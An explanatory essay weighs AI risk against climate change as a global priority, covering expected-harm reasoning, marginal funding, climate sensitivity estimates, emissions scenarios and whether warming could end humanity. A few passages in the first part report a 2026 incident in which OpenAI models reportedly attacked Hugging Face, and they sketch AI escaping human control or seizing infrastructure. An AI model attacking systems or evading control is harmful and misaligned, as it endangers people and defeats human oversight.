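# AI risk versus climate change as a global priority

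## What ranking AI above climate change means

Governments, charities and donors have limited money, staff and political time for preventing large-scale harm. Some researchers and philanthropists argue that reducing the danger from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) should come before further work on climate change. They mostly worry about future AI systems that outperform people and escape human control, or that help someone build a weapon able to kill a large part of humanity. Climate change, caused mainly by burning fossil fuels, is better understood and is already making heatwaves deadlier, strengthening storms and ruining crops. Critics argue that the AI danger is speculative, that it is real but smaller, or that the race to build AI does its own damage, including to the climate.

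The dispute became prominent in September 2026. Early that month, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic over safety concerns. *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change* (Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues, 2026) describes the many warnings that followed, which predicted that by the end of the decade machines would reach artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work), go rogue and perhaps destroy humanity. The paper traces the outcry to a series of cybersecurity incidents, especially one in July in which OpenAI models reportedly attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

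Later in September, as world leaders gathered at the United Nations, the journalist Chico Harlan asked in a New York Times article whether AI had overtaken climate change as a threat to humanity. The Malaysian newspaper The Star republished the article on 12 October as *The big threat has been climate change. Now comes AI* (2026). Toby Ord, an Oxford researcher who wrote *The Precipice*, a book on risks to humanity's survival, told Harlan that he considers AI the greater risk of bringing humanity to an end. Harlan was more guarded. He described the science linking fossil fuels to warming as settled but the AI danger as still mostly conjecture, and wrote that even the boldest forecasts of extinction often give little detail about how it would happen.

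Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, had made the comparison earlier, in May 2023, just after leaving Google to speak freely about the technology's dangers. He told Reuters that climate change is "a huge risk too" but that AI "might end up being more urgent". The remark reached many readers through Daniel (2023), under the headline *The ‘godfather of A.I.’ says his technology is a bigger threat*, which used "bigger" where Hinton had said "more urgent".

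António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, warned of both AI and climate change in three speeches in 2025 and 2026 without ranking them. In January 2025 he told an audience at Davos that the nuclear threat had been joined by the climate crisis and "the ungoverned expansion of Artificial Intelligence", and that these two needed far more attention and action, according to the UN's transcript. On 16 September 2026 he told reporters that the world faces "three existential threats": runaway AI, the climate crisis and deepening inequalities. He gave nearly half his remarks to AI, according to the UN's news report, which Global Issues carried as *AI, climate and conflicts top Guterres's agenda ahead of General Assembly* (2026). He returned to the same three threats when he addressed world leaders on 22 September, as ABC News' *UN chief says power has polarized the world* (2026) reported.

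### Four questions behind one ranking

Ord, Hinton and Guterres do not contradict each other, because each was talking about a different kind of priority. Asking whether AI or climate change is the bigger priority can mean at least four things: which causes more expected harm, which is more urgent, where the next dollar or worker should go, and which deserves more public attention.

Expected harm is the harm of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, summed over all the outcomes. If *p* stands for a probability and *h* for the harm that goes with it, then

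expected harm = *p*₁*h*₁ + *p*₂*h*₂ + *p*₃*h*₃ + …

A 1% chance of 100 million deaths and a 50% chance of 2 million deaths both come to one million expected deaths. Much of the public argument compares only worst cases. Harlan wrote, for instance, that the worst AI scenario, human extinction, makes other earthly worries look slight. That is true of the scenario, but its expected harm also depends on how likely it is. A one-in-a-billion chance of killing all eight billion people alive amounts to eight expected deaths. Ord compared only how likely each problem is to end humanity, and warming can do a great deal of harm without ending it.

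One problem is more urgent than another when a year's delay in acting on it does more harm. A small problem with a near deadline can be more urgent than a large one that allows decades of work. The commentator Jack Hopkins (2026), in *We Know How to Stop Climate Change and Won’t*, had called AI the bigger priority, then decided that he had put it too broadly. He wrote that people on both sides argue about magnitude "when the real difference is TIME", because AI is developing faster than laws and institutions can adapt. He is not an authority on either subject, but his correction is sound, and it brings him close to what Hinton told Reuters. It does not establish that AI is more urgent, though, because carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, so a year of delay on climate also does damage that later cuts in emissions do not undo.

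Donors and people choosing a career are deciding where to put one more dollar or worker, which economists call a decision at the margin. A problem has *priority at the margin* when that dollar or worker would do the most good there, given what others already spend. Priority can therefore change as money moves. If many donors shifted from climate to AI, the best AI projects would eventually be fully funded, and the next dollar would then do more good in climate. So a person can put AI first at the margin and still want the world to spend far more in total on climate than on AI safety.

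Public attention is a separate resource, and politicians have little of it to give. Harlan reported that climate activists feared losing the attention they had. He expected Xi Jinping and Donald Trump, who lead the two countries with the largest greenhouse gas emissions, to discuss AI safety at their upcoming meeting in Washington. He thought climate change, which Trump calls a hoax, was unlikely to be on the agenda. Attention does not follow the size of a problem very closely. Seth Baum, who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a research group, told Harlan that people come to treat gradual changes as normal. Problems also differ in how much attention they need. Cutting emissions requires laws, taxes and building projects that voters must tolerate for decades, while some work on AI safety needs a few hundred specialists and very little public attention.

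A person can rank climate change first on one question and AI first on another without contradicting herself. In an invented example, Ana has $10 million to give away. She expects warming to kill 40 million people this century. She thinks there is a 0.2% chance that AI kills all eight billion people, which is 16 million expected deaths, so she ranks climate change first on expected harm. But other donors and governments have already funded the best climate projects, and she estimates that her money would remove one four-millionth of the harm from warming, or 10 deaths. AI safety has few funders, and she estimates that the same sum would remove one hundred-thousandth of the AI risk, or 160 expected deaths. She therefore ranks AI first on where the next dollar should go. She may also think AI is more urgent, because she expects its dangerous period to come within ten years, and still want newspapers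 to write more about climate change, because climate policy depends on voters.

The numbers are made up to produce that result, and different ones could just as easily produce the opposite. If Ana decided that nobody yet knows how to make AI safer, so that her $10 million would remove less than one part in 1.6 million of the risk, the climate project would win, even though her view of how dangerous each problem is had not changed. Alternatively, if she also counted the people who would never be born because of human extinction, AI would come first on expected harm as well.

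### Existential risk, global catastrophe and the three-part test

Much of the disagreement is about how bad the worst outcomes are, and people use the word "existential" for very different outcomes. In the research literature, an *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects, such as a takeover by AI systems that left survivors permanently powerless. A *global catastrophe* is harm on the scale of hundreds of millions of deaths or worse, from which recovery is still possible. Guterres was using "existential" more loosely. Deepening inequalities do not threaten extinction, and at Davos he described the climate crisis and ungoverned AI as threatening to "upend life as we know it", which is a lower bar. Climate change is an existential threat in that looser sense. Whether it is one in the strict sense is a hard factual question, partly because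 warming may do its worst damage as a *risk factor* that makes other catastrophes, such as a major war, more likely.

To decide where to spend the next dollar, effective altruists (members of a movement that tries to work out, by evidence and calculation, how money and careers can do the most good) assess a problem's scale, neglectedness and solvability. Scale is how much harm the whole problem does in expectation. Neglectedness is how few resources it already receives relative to its size. Solvability, or tractability, is how much of the problem a given increase in resources would remove. Multiplying estimates of the three gives a rough figure for the good an extra dollar would do. A very low value on one can therefore outweigh high values on the other two, so spending money on an enormous danger that nobody can do anything about does little good.

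### The argument for putting AI first

"Putting AI first" can mean two nearly opposite things. Some technology leaders argue for building advanced AI quickly, partly in the hope that it will help to solve the climate crisis. The researchers and donors who rank AI *risk* first want more effort to prevent severe harm from AI, and many of them would like companies to build it more slowly. Their case, put as premises, is roughly this:

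1. Advanced AI has a substantial chance of causing an existential catastrophe in the coming decades.
2. Climate change has a much smaller chance of causing one, even counting its effect as a risk factor.
3. An existential catastrophe would be so much worse than any catastrophe from which humanity recovers that this gap outweighs the greater and more certain harm that warming does short of extinction.
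4. Work on AI safety receives far less money and far fewer people than work on climate change, so good projects still lack both.
5. More money and more people can reduce the risk from AI.
6. Moving effort towards AI risk does not cause harm elsewhere, above all to the climate, that is large enough to cancel the gain.

Therefore the next dollar or worker should go to reducing AI risk rather than to climate change.

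Ranking AI above climate change is only a claim about where additional money and effort should go. It does not imply that climate change is a minor problem, that anyone should cut existing climate budgets, or that AI deserves more space in the news.

The most criticised premise is AI's chance of causing a catastrophe. Hattiangadi and colleagues reject the claims of an imminent AGI apocalypse as spurious, and if they are right, the rest of the argument has little support. Bhattacharya and Bera, in *Our house is on fire*, a climate newsletter from the Indian newspaper Mint, repeat the odds then in circulation, a 10–25% chance that AI destabilises civilisation or even ends human life within about a decade. They call these odds "unscientific in their mathematical basis" but think that odds so high deserve to be taken seriously. They still conclude that people should fear climate change more.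 The probability is hard to assess partly because the scenarios vary so much. Harlan's article includes an engineered microbe, the launch of nuclear weapons and a rogue system that seizes infrastructure while people go hungry. Baum described to him a slower route, in which people automate more and more until the whole system runs itself, and then something goes wrong. A probability for "AI catastrophe" may cover all of these or only a few.

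The lower the probability that AI kills everyone, the more the case for ranking AI first depends on the claim that extinction is especially bad. A 10% chance means 800 million expected deaths among people now alive, and a person who gives no weight to future generations could still rank AI first on that figure. (The newsletter's 10–25% cannot be used directly in this calculation because it includes outcomes well short of extinction.) At a 0.01% chance, the figure falls to 800,000, and the case for AI on scale would rest mostly on the generations that extinction would prevent. The objection that it is wrong to weigh those generations heavily is therefore strong against the low-probability version of the argument and much weaker against the high-probability version. Leah Stokes, an environmental policy professor at the University of California, Santa Barbara, objects to both versions, arguing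 that climate change is already killing people and the AI threat is hypothetical.

In 2023 interviews, Hinton said the remedy for climate change is known, "just stop burning carbon", but for AI "it's not at all clear what you should do". Harlan made the same contrast three years later, saying that solar power and electric vehicles were proven and plentiful while AI risk had no solutions yet. This contrast does not obviously help Hinton's side, since a donor could reasonably conclude that climate money will achieve something definite while AI money may achieve nothing. Hinton concluded that AI needs a lot of resources now to find out what can be done. Both inferences are coherent, because early research on an unsolved problem can be unusually valuable or completely wasted, and it is hard to tell which in advance. The claim that extra money reduces AI risk is therefore probably the least certain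 of the six, although critics of the ranking attack it less often than the forecasts of doom.

AI and climate change are connected through the side effects of building AI. Hattiangadi and colleagues dismiss the idea of an AI apocalypse and regard reckless "hyperscaling", the rushed construction of computing capacity in the race to AGI, as a bigger threat. This is a strong argument against building AI faster, but a much weaker one against spending on AI safety, since money for safety research or for rules that slow the race doesn't pay for data centres and may even reduce their number. The argument against safety spending would be stronger if alarm about AI drew concern or political support away from the climate.

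Many people in the debate accept without much argument that climate change is much less likely than AI to end humanity. Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft and for years a funder of climate work, argued in a 2025 essay that climate change will not wipe out humanity, and published another in August 2026 on the dangers of AI. Harlan noted that Gates's view of the climate is contested, and for the other side he interviewed Katherine Richardson, a University of Copenhagen professor who studies how far people can push the Earth's systems. She told him that almost all human progress, from the Stone Age to the Renaissance, took place within a narrow band of temperatures, and that nobody knows whether people can thrive in a world two or three degrees warmer. She too spoke of losing control of the process. On current policies and trends, scientists expect about 2.6°C of warming above pre-industrial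 levels, down from earlier projections of around 4°C. That is a central estimate, and the claim that climate change is much less likely to end humanity depends on how much hotter than that the world could plausibly become.

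## How likely extreme warming is

How far warming could exceed the central estimate depends on how much greenhouse gas people emit and how strongly the climate responds, both of which are uncertain. Scientists measure the response by *climate sensitivity*, the eventual warming from a doubling of the carbon dioxide in the air. Extreme warming could result from very high emissions and ordinary sensitivity, or from moderate emissions and very high sensitivity. Over the past decade, the encouraging news has been mainly about emissions and the worrying news mainly about sensitivity, which is partly why well-informed people disagree about whether the danger has shrunk.

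### From carbon dioxide to degrees

Each doubling of carbon dioxide adds roughly the same amount of warming. The eventual rise therefore depends on how many doublings have taken place since pre-industrial times, when the air held about 280 parts per million (ppm):

eventual warming = *S* × log₂(*C* / 280)

Here *S* is climate sensitivity in °C, *C* is the concentration in ppm, and log₂ gives the number of doublings. A concentration of 700 ppm is 2.5 times the pre-industrial level, or 1.32 doublings. With a sensitivity of 3 °C, near the middle of current estimates, the eventual warming is 3 × 1.32, or about 4 °C. With a sensitivity of 4.5 °C, the same emissions lead to about 6 °C.

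The oceans take centuries to warm through, so neither figure describes the year 2100. For the nearer term, scientists use the *transient climate response*, the warming by the time carbon dioxide has doubled after rising by 1% a year. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, considers a value between 1.4 and 2.2 °C likely, according to *Impacts and risks of "realistic" global warming projections for the 21st century* (2024). On those values, the world would have warmed by 1.8 to 2.9 °C when carbon dioxide reached 700 ppm. The rest of the 4 or 6 °C would come long after 2100, and in full only if the concentration stayed at 700 ppm. If people stopped emitting, the oceans and forests would keep absorbing carbon dioxide, and much of the delayed warming would never happen.

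### Weitzman's fat tail

*Tail risk* is the chance of outcomes far worse than the central estimate. A tail is *fat* when that chance falls slowly as outcomes get worse, and *thin* when it falls quickly. For example, two invented forecasts could both centre on 3 °C and give a 10% chance of more than 4.5 °C. One follows a bell curve, which has a thin tail, and gives warming above 9 °C a chance of about one in seven million. In the other, the chance of exceeding a given level of warming falls to an eighth each time that level doubles, so warming above 9 °C has a 1.25% chance, almost 100,000 times higher than in the first.

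Suppose that each doubling of the warming multiplies the damage by sixteen. Under the fat-tailed forecast, each doubling also cuts the probability to an eighth, so it adds twice as much to the expected damage as the doubling before. The expected damage therefore grows without limit, and the central case hardly affects it. Under the bell curve, the probability falls so fast that extreme warming adds almost nothing to the expected damage.

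In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman argued that the fat tail comes from ignorance. Scientists infer climate sensitivity from limited evidence, so they are unsure about both the middle and the spread of its possible values. In standard statistics, uncertainty about the spread turns a bell curve into a fat-tailed distribution. Weitzman combined this with a common economic assumption, that the loss of welfare grows without bound as people's consumption approaches zero. The expected loss is then infinite, a result he called the "dismal theorem". He roughly estimated a 5% chance of eventually exceeding 10 °C and a 1% chance of exceeding 20 °C, allowing for carbon released by warming soils and seabeds.

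William Nordhaus, the Yale economist who pioneered cost-benefit models of warming, objected that the infinite expected loss comes from the assumption about welfare. If the worst possible loss has a finite value, the expected loss is finite too, and its size depends on that value. He also pointed out that the reasoning would justify almost unlimited spending against any fat-tailed danger, however remote. Weitzman accepted that other dangers might qualify, and his own candidates included runaway computer systems. The theorem therefore can't settle whether climate should rank above AI. But its more modest lesson, that comparing only central estimates may leave out most of the expected harm, seems right.

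*Climate Shock* (2015), by Gernot Wagner and Weitzman, put the chance of eventually passing 6 °C at roughly one in ten if greenhouse gases reached the equivalent of 700 ppm of carbon dioxide. This estimate does not depend on infinite quantities. Passing 6 °C at 700 ppm requires a climate sensitivity above about 4.5 °C (6 ÷ 1.32), which was then the top of the IPCC's "likely" range of 1.5 to 4.5 °C. A moderately skewed distribution with a 78% chance that sensitivity falls within that range gives an 11% chance that it exceeds 4.5 °C.

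### Evidence for a lower ceiling on sensitivity

That range had barely changed for decades, according to *Emergent constraints on climate sensitivities* (2020). Then *An assessment of Earth's climate sensitivity using multiple lines of evidence* (2020), by Sherwood, Webb and 23 colleagues, combined three kinds of evidence: the physics of feedbacks such as clouds, the warming measured since the nineteenth century, and the record of ancient climates. The measured warming is weak evidence against high values, because particles from burning coal and oil have offset an uncertain amount of warming. The last ice age is much stronger evidence. Carbon dioxide was then around 190 ppm, and a very sensitive climate would have cooled by far more than the assessment's estimate of roughly 5 °C. Sherwood and colleagues considered this strong evidence against sensitivities above 4.5 °C, and they found values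 below 2 °C hard to reconcile with any of the three kinds of evidence.

Their baseline calculation gave a 66% chance that sensitivity lies between 2.6 and 3.9 °C and a 90% chance that it lies between 2.3 and 4.7 °C. In 2021 the IPCC gave slightly wider ranges, 2.5 to 4.0 °C as likely and 2.0 to 5.0 °C as very likely, though it had only medium confidence in the 5 °C limit. A few researchers argue for lower values. *Impacts and risks* supports this view and cites a likely range of 1.75 to 2.7 °C.

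The chance of extreme warming changes less than one would expect from the narrower ranges. The table below compares the chances in *Climate Shock* with those implied by Sherwood and colleagues' baseline, assuming a smooth skewed curve through the upper ends of their two ranges.

| Greenhouse gases (ppm, carbon dioxide equivalent) | Sensitivity needed to pass 6 °C | Chance, Wagner and Weitzman | Chance, Sherwood and colleagues' baseline |
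|---|---|---|---|
| 550 | 6.2 °C | 3% | under 1% |
| 650 | 4.9 °C | 8% | about 3% |
| 700 | 4.5 °C | 11% | 6–7% |
| 800 | 4.0 °C | 17% | about 16% |

The newer evidence removes most of the risk of 6 °C of warming at 550 ppm but almost none at 800 ppm, where an unremarkable sensitivity of 4 °C is enough to cause it. Sherwood and colleagues also tested their debatable assumptions, and the least favourable test raised the top of their 66% range for sensitivity to 4.5 °C. That would make the chance of 6 °C at 700 ppm about one in six, higher than Wagner and Weitzman's estimate. The research has therefore made very high sensitivity look less likely, but much of the reassurance depends on concentrations staying well below 700 ppm.

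An estimate of climate sensitivity can have a narrow likely range and still have a fat tail. Some researchers estimate sensitivity using "emergent constraints". They look for something observable, such as the behaviour of tropical clouds, that varies across climate models in step with the models' sensitivity, then use real-world observations of it to identify the plausible models. *How are emergent constraints quantifying uncertainty and what do they leave behind?* (2019) recalculated several published constraints with less confidence that the relationship holds in the real world. In some cases the 66% range hardly moved, yet the probability of extreme sensitivity rose. Sherwood and colleagues relied mainly on other evidence, but a donor worried about catastrophe has reason to be wary of any estimate given only as a likely range.

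### The retreat from the highest emissions scenarios

Climate modellers project future warming using shared emissions scenarios. The best known, RCP8.5, assumes enough greenhouse gas to add 8.5 watts of heating per square metre of the Earth's surface by 2100. In the IPCC's 2021 assessment, its successor, SSP5-8.5, led to about 4.4 °C of warming by the end of the century, with a very likely range that reached 5.7 °C. Warming of 6 °C this century was therefore unlikely even under the kind of scenario that most of the most alarming studies used.

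In April 2026 the group that designs these scenarios published the set that modellers will use for the IPCC's next assessment (Van Vuuren and colleagues, 2026, *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7*). The set includes high scenarios for exploring extreme risks, medium ones based on current policy, and low ones in line with international agreements. The group judged that the emissions in SSP5-8.5 had become "implausible" because renewable energy has become cheaper, governments have adopted climate policies and emissions have recently grown more slowly.

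In *RCP8.5 is Officially Dead*, Roger Pielke Jr. (2026), a political scientist and long-standing critic of RCP8.5, welcomed the decision but disputed the reasons. He does not accept that cheap renewables or climate policy made the scenario implausible, and he considers the research that relied on it to be "built on a foundation of sand". Climate scientists at the blog RealClimate (2026), in *Scenarios, schmenarios…*, called this account of the change a fantasy. They explained that modellers replace their scenarios in every round, and that RCP8.5 and its companions were meant to span what researchers had already published, not to forecast the future. RealClimate is right about the origin of RCP8.5, but Pielke is right that eminent scientists described it as the path the world was on. He quotes Chris Field, who co-chaired an IPCC working group, and Marcia McNutt, president of the US National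 Academy of Sciences, defending the label "business as usual" as late as 2021.

If van Vuuren and colleagues are right, human action reduced a real danger, and reversing that action could increase it again. If Pielke is right, the danger was always smaller than some researchers estimated.

According to *The Retreat Continues* (Pielke, 2026), SSP5-8.5 assumed that people would emit 7,380 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from fossil fuels by 2100. The final version of the new High scenario assumes 3,438 billion tonnes, and the Medium scenario 2,528 billion. The UN Environment Programme estimates that every 200 billion tonnes adds about 0.1 °C to peak warming. At that rate, replacing SSP5-8.5 with High lowers the top of the range by roughly 2 °C, and High is only about 0.5 °C above Medium. High is an exploratory case that assumes a deep political and technological break from current trends.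 Medium continues the policies of 2025, but its designers warn against treating it as the most likely future.

### Current-policy warming

Projections for the world's current path have fallen too. In 2014 the IPCC expected between 3.7 and 4.8 °C of warming by 2100 if governments made no further effort to cut emissions, which is the source of the familiar "4 °C". Current projections include policies adopted since then, so the old and new figures measure somewhat different things, but the drop still reflects real changes. Emissions grew by an average of 1.7% a year from 1990 to 2015 and by 0.8% a year after that, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). Solar capacity has grown seven times faster than forecasters expected when governments adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015, according to Scripps News' *UN report calls out US emissions* (2026).

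UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2026*, published on 21 October, puts warming on current policies at 2.8 °C by 2100. The South African newspaper Mail & Guardian (2026), in *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target*, reported that temperatures would keep rising after 2100. If countries carried out all their climate pledges and made similar efforts afterwards, warming would reach 2.6 °C. If they also met their long-term net-zero targets, it would reach about 2.1 °C. By convention, UNEP gives the level that the world has a 66% chance of staying within, rather than a middle estimate. The Polish outlet OKO.press (2026), in *ONZ*, reported this probability for the 2.6 °C figure. Warming on current policies therefore has about a one in three chance of exceeding 2.8 °C.

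Climate Action Tracker, an independent project that assesses governments' policies, gave a central estimate of 2.7 °C of warming, with a range of 2.2 to 3.4 °C, in its *Warming Projections Global Update* (November 2026). Its most optimistic case, in which governments do everything they have announced, gives 1.9 °C.

Projections of warming under current policies have stopped improving, at least for now. Climate Action Tracker's estimate was 2.7 °C from 2021 to 2024. It dipped to 2.6 °C in 2025 and has since returned to 2.7 °C, mostly because the project revised its data. UNEP's estimate fell from 3.1 °C in 2024 to 2.8 °C in 2025, but its *Emissions Gap Report 2025* attributed 0.1 °C of that fall to changes in method and expected the American withdrawal from the Paris Agreement to cancel another 0.1 °C. Extrapolating the earlier fall from 4 °C therefore assumes progress that neither organisation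 has measured lately.

These projections also allow a rough answer to Wagner and Weitzman's question. In the IPCC's 2021 assessment, a middle scenario with about 2.7 °C of warming by 2100 had total heating equivalent to roughly 620 to 650 ppm of carbon dioxide. If the air stayed at the equivalent of 650 ppm for centuries, the chance of eventually passing 6 °C would be about 3% on Sherwood and colleagues' baseline. The IPCC gave the same scenario only about a 5% chance of exceeding 3.5 °C in 2100. A chance of a few per cent is far from negligible for an outcome this bad, but it is well below one in ten.

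### Reasons to doubt that the tail is thin

James Hansen, who directed NASA's climate research institute for three decades, thinks the IPCC's estimate of climate sensitivity is too low. *Global Warming Has Accelerated* (2025), which he wrote with colleagues, estimates sensitivity at about 4.5 °C. At that value, 6 °C of warming at 700 ppm would be the expected outcome rather than an unlikely extreme.

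Much of the disagreement concerns aerosols, the fine particles from burning fuel that reflect sunlight and cool the planet. A simple energy budget shows why they matter so much:

*S* = *F*₂ × *T* / (*W* − *A* − *N*)

*F*₂ is the heating from a doubling of carbon dioxide, about 3.9 watts per square metre. *T* is the warming so far (1.1 °C), *W* the heating from greenhouse gases and other warming influences (3.8 watts), *N* the heat still flowing into the oceans (0.8 watts), and *A* the cooling from aerosols. The values for *T*, *W* and *N* are round numbers close to the IPCC's for the 2010s. The more warming aerosols have offset, the more sensitive the climate must be to have warmed as much as it has. Sensitivity is 2.3 °C if aerosols cancel 1.1 watts, 3.3 °C if they cancel 1.7 watts, and 4.3 °C if they cancel 2.0 watts.

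Hansen's group argues that aerosols have masked more warming than the IPCC assumes. In 2020 new rules sharply cut the sulphur in shipping fuel, and the group attributes much of the unusual heat of 2023 and 2024 to the loss of reflective particles and clouds that the sulphur had produced. Cleaner air raises temperatures whatever the climate sensitivity, because it exposes warming that pollution had masked. Many other climate scientists think the group overstates the shipping effect, and a couple of hot years is a short record for estimating climate sensitivity.

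Neither side can dismiss the ice-age evidence as easily. Hansen and his colleagues use reconstructions in which the planet was about 7 °C colder, compared with roughly 5 °C in Sherwood and colleagues' assessment. If the same change in heating caused a larger change in temperature, climate sensitivity is higher. The strongest argument against extreme warming therefore depends partly on a disputed estimate of the temperature 20,000 years ago.

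In a 2025 paper in *Science*, Gunnar Myhre and his colleagues compared climate models with satellite measurements of the growth in the Earth's energy imbalance, the gap between the heat it absorbs and the heat it gives off. Models with a climate sensitivity below about 2.9 °C did not reproduce the observed trend. This is evidence against the low end of the range, and it would raise the central estimate somewhat if it holds up. It provides much less evidence about values above 4.5 °C. The satellite record also covers only about two decades, in which natural swings and falling pollution both affected the trend.

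Even someone who thinks Hansen is probably wrong should give his estimate some weight. It implies a roughly even chance of passing 6 °C at 700 ppm, while the baseline from Sherwood and colleagues implies 6.5%. If she gives Hansen's estimate a 15% weight and the baseline 85%, her combined chance is 0.15 × 50% + 0.85 × 6.5%, or about 13%, which is higher than the estimate in *Climate Shock*. Over half of that comes from the estimate she thinks is probably wrong. The result depends more on the weight given to dissenters than on the exact width of any published range, and no formula determines that weight.

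The sensitivity formula starts from a given concentration, so it leaves out the extra warming from carbon-cycle feedbacks. Warming can itself raise the concentration, as permafrost, wetlands and burning forests release carbon dioxide and methane. Common Dreams' *World Barreling Toward 'Irrecoverable Overshoot of 1.5°C'* (2026) reports that Ben Poulter of Spark Climate Solutions, a non-profit that studies such emissions, called for faster monitoring of them when he and his co-authors published a study in September 2026. Van Vuuren and colleagues want modellers to run most of the new scenarios from emissions instead of fixed concentrations, so that the models calculate how much carbon the land and oceans will absorb. The results should represent the uncertainty from these feedbacks better than earlier rounds of modelling did.

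Tipping elements, parts of the climate system that may change abruptly or irreversibly past some threshold, make temperature a less reliable guide to danger. Bill Hare, who heads the research institute Climate Analytics, said that warming of 2.6 °C would probably kill the coral reefs, turn the Amazon rainforest into grassland, destabilise ice sheets and shut down the Atlantic circulation that warms Europe, according to Common Dreams' *'Little to No Measurable Progress' on Climate* (2025). Apart from the loss of the Amazon's stored carbon, most of these changes would add little to the global average temperature, but they would make a given temperature more dangerous. Hare's forecast is at the pessimistic end, particularly on the Atlantic circulation, but a low probability of extreme warming does not guarantee a low probability of extreme harm.

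Governments can also undo the policies behind the lower projections. In the United States, the Trump administration has ordered coal plants to stay open, ended tax credits for wind and solar power and reversed the official finding that greenhouse gases endanger health. UNEP estimates that these changes add 0.9 billion tonnes to global emissions in 2030 and 1.5 billion in 2035, and raise projected warming by 0.1 to 0.2 °C (Último Segundo, 2026, *Emissões devem cair 18% até 2030 para frear aquecimento, diz ONU*). Anne Olhoff, who led UNEP's report, attributed this year's worse outlook to the American withdrawal and to upward revisions of past emissions (Daily Sabah, *UN warns world on course for 2.6 C warming this century*).

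The effect of one large country's policy reversal is therefore small compared with the uncertainty about climate sensitivity, which changes eventual warming by 2 °C at 700 ppm. Policy reversal would threaten a return to the old extremes only if many countries joined in and cheap solar power failed to hold emissions down. That looks unlikely, and even the new High scenario, which assumes such a reversal, has less than half the fossil emissions of SSP5-8.5. High sensitivity is the most serious reason for doubt, because no government can reverse it and scientists may not settle the question for decades.

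### When a thinner tail changes the ranking

A lower chance of extreme warming matters most to people who put climate change first because they fear it could end humanity. In a 2022 report, John Halstead considered extinction from warming very unlikely, partly because of lower emissions projections. Suppose someone thinks 6 °C of warming has a 10% chance of happening and would carry a one-in-ten risk of permanent collapse. Extreme warming then adds 1 percentage point to her estimate of existential risk. If she lowers the chance of 6 °C to 3%, it adds only 0.3 points. If she puts the existential risk from AI at 0.5%, that revision moves AI above extreme warming. The one-in-ten figure is invented, and it affects the result as much as the chance of 6 °C does, so better climate projections can't settle the ranking on their own.

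Someone who ranks climate change first because of heat deaths, failed harvests and flooded cities at 2 to 3 °C has much less reason to change her mind. The central forecast already includes those harms, so ruling out a sensitivity of 6 °C hardly affects them. If Myhre and colleagues' evidence holds, they will be worse than expected. The fall in projected warming from 4 °C to 2.7 °C did reduce the expected harms, because it lowered the central forecast as well as the chance of extreme warming, but the central forecast has barely moved since 2021.

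Cutting emissions also works partly as insurance against extreme warming. By the formula, a given reduction in concentration prevents 50% more warming if sensitivity is 4.5 °C than if it is 3 °C, so it helps most when warming is worst. As extreme warming becomes less likely, this insurance becomes less valuable, but the value of preventing ordinary warming stays much the same. Donors should therefore reconsider climate work if they supported it mainly as insurance, but they have little reason to if their aim was to prevent harm at 2.7 °C.

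## Whether warming could cause extinction or collapse

Warming might end humanity or permanently cripple it directly, through heat, hunger, flooding or runaway climate change, or indirectly, by making war or other disasters more likely. Most researchers on both sides think the direct effects would fall well short of extinction. They disagree mainly about the indirect effects, for which there is very little evidence.

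### The direct routes

The supply of fossil fuel roughly limits how much warming people can cause. *Climate change*, a profile by the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours, gives 2,860 billion tonnes of carbon as its highest estimate of what people could ever extract. Burning it all would release about 10,500 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, three times the fossil emissions in the new High scenario, and raise the concentration to around 2,000 ppm. Halstead's book-length report *Climate Change & Longtermism* (2022) estimates that burning all recoverable fuel would most likely cause 7 °C of warming, with a one in six chance of more than 9.5 °C. Halstead struggles to find a plausible scenario in which people do this, because it would take big advances in coal mining and a dramatic slowdown in clean energy.

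People cool themselves by sweating, which works only if the sweat evaporates. The *wet-bulb temperature*, the lowest temperature that evaporating water can produce in the surrounding air, measures how well sweat can evaporate. At a sustained wet-bulb temperature of 35 °C, even a healthy person resting in the shade cannot shed heat and will die. Steven Sherwood and Matthew Huber calculated in 2010 that some regions would start to pass this limit at about 7 °C of global warming, and that most of the land where people now live would pass it at 11 to 12 °C. Later laboratory experiments found that young, healthy adults begin to overheat at a wet-bulb temperature nearer 31 °C, so dangerous heat would occur with less warming than this calculation implies.

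80,000 Hours expects that 13 °C of warming would make outdoor work impossible for most of the year in the tropics and for about half the year in today's temperate regions. It also expects that a large part of the land would remain habitable and that air conditioning would protect many people elsewhere. Air conditioning depends on electricity, however, and *Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022), an article calling for research on worst-case warming, gives the example of a cyclone that destroys the power supply before a deadly heatwave.

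Crops have limits too, because the chemical reactions that keep plants alive fail when it gets too hot. 80,000 Hours thinks more than 10 °C of warming would probably destroy farming in India and places with similar climates. According to *Summary of John Halstead’s Book-Length Report on Existential Risks From Climate Change*, Halstead concluded that even 9.5 °C would not destroy agriculture worldwide. He also concluded that at 4 °C the world will very probably grow more food than it does today, because yields keep rising. Many studies cover warming of up to about 4.4 °C, but Halstead notes that few go higher, which makes his claim about 9.5 °C much less certain. An expert 80,000 Hours consulted guessed that droughts and failed harvests in a world 13 °C warmer would kill hundreds of millions of people.

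Of the ways warming could cause extinction or collapse, rising seas are the easiest to rule out. With 5 °C of warming, the IPCC expects seas to rise about a metre by 2100, or two metres in the worst case. If all the world's ice melted, which would take many centuries, seas would rise by at most about 80 metres, flooding 50 major cities but leaving most land dry. How many people suffer depends heavily on how fast the seas rise. Tokyo sank about four metres in the 20th century, at around 40 millimetres a year, and flood defences protected it. If the West Antarctic ice sheet collapsed, Halstead expects seas to rise five metres in a century, or 50 millimetres a year, and many coastal countries could not afford defences like Tokyo's.

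A runaway greenhouse effect would kill everyone. Warmer air holds more water vapour, itself a greenhouse gas, so past some point the warming would feed itself and the oceans would evaporate. Venus appears to have lost its ocean this way. Models suggest that triggering this on Earth would take at least 3,000 ppm of carbon dioxide, more than people could reach by burning all the recoverable fossil fuel. Earth has also been more than 17 °C hotter than now several times without a runaway effect. Halstead thinks the same evidence counts against a milder scenario, in which feedbacks that start at 2 to 4 °C of warming eventually make the world uninhabitable.

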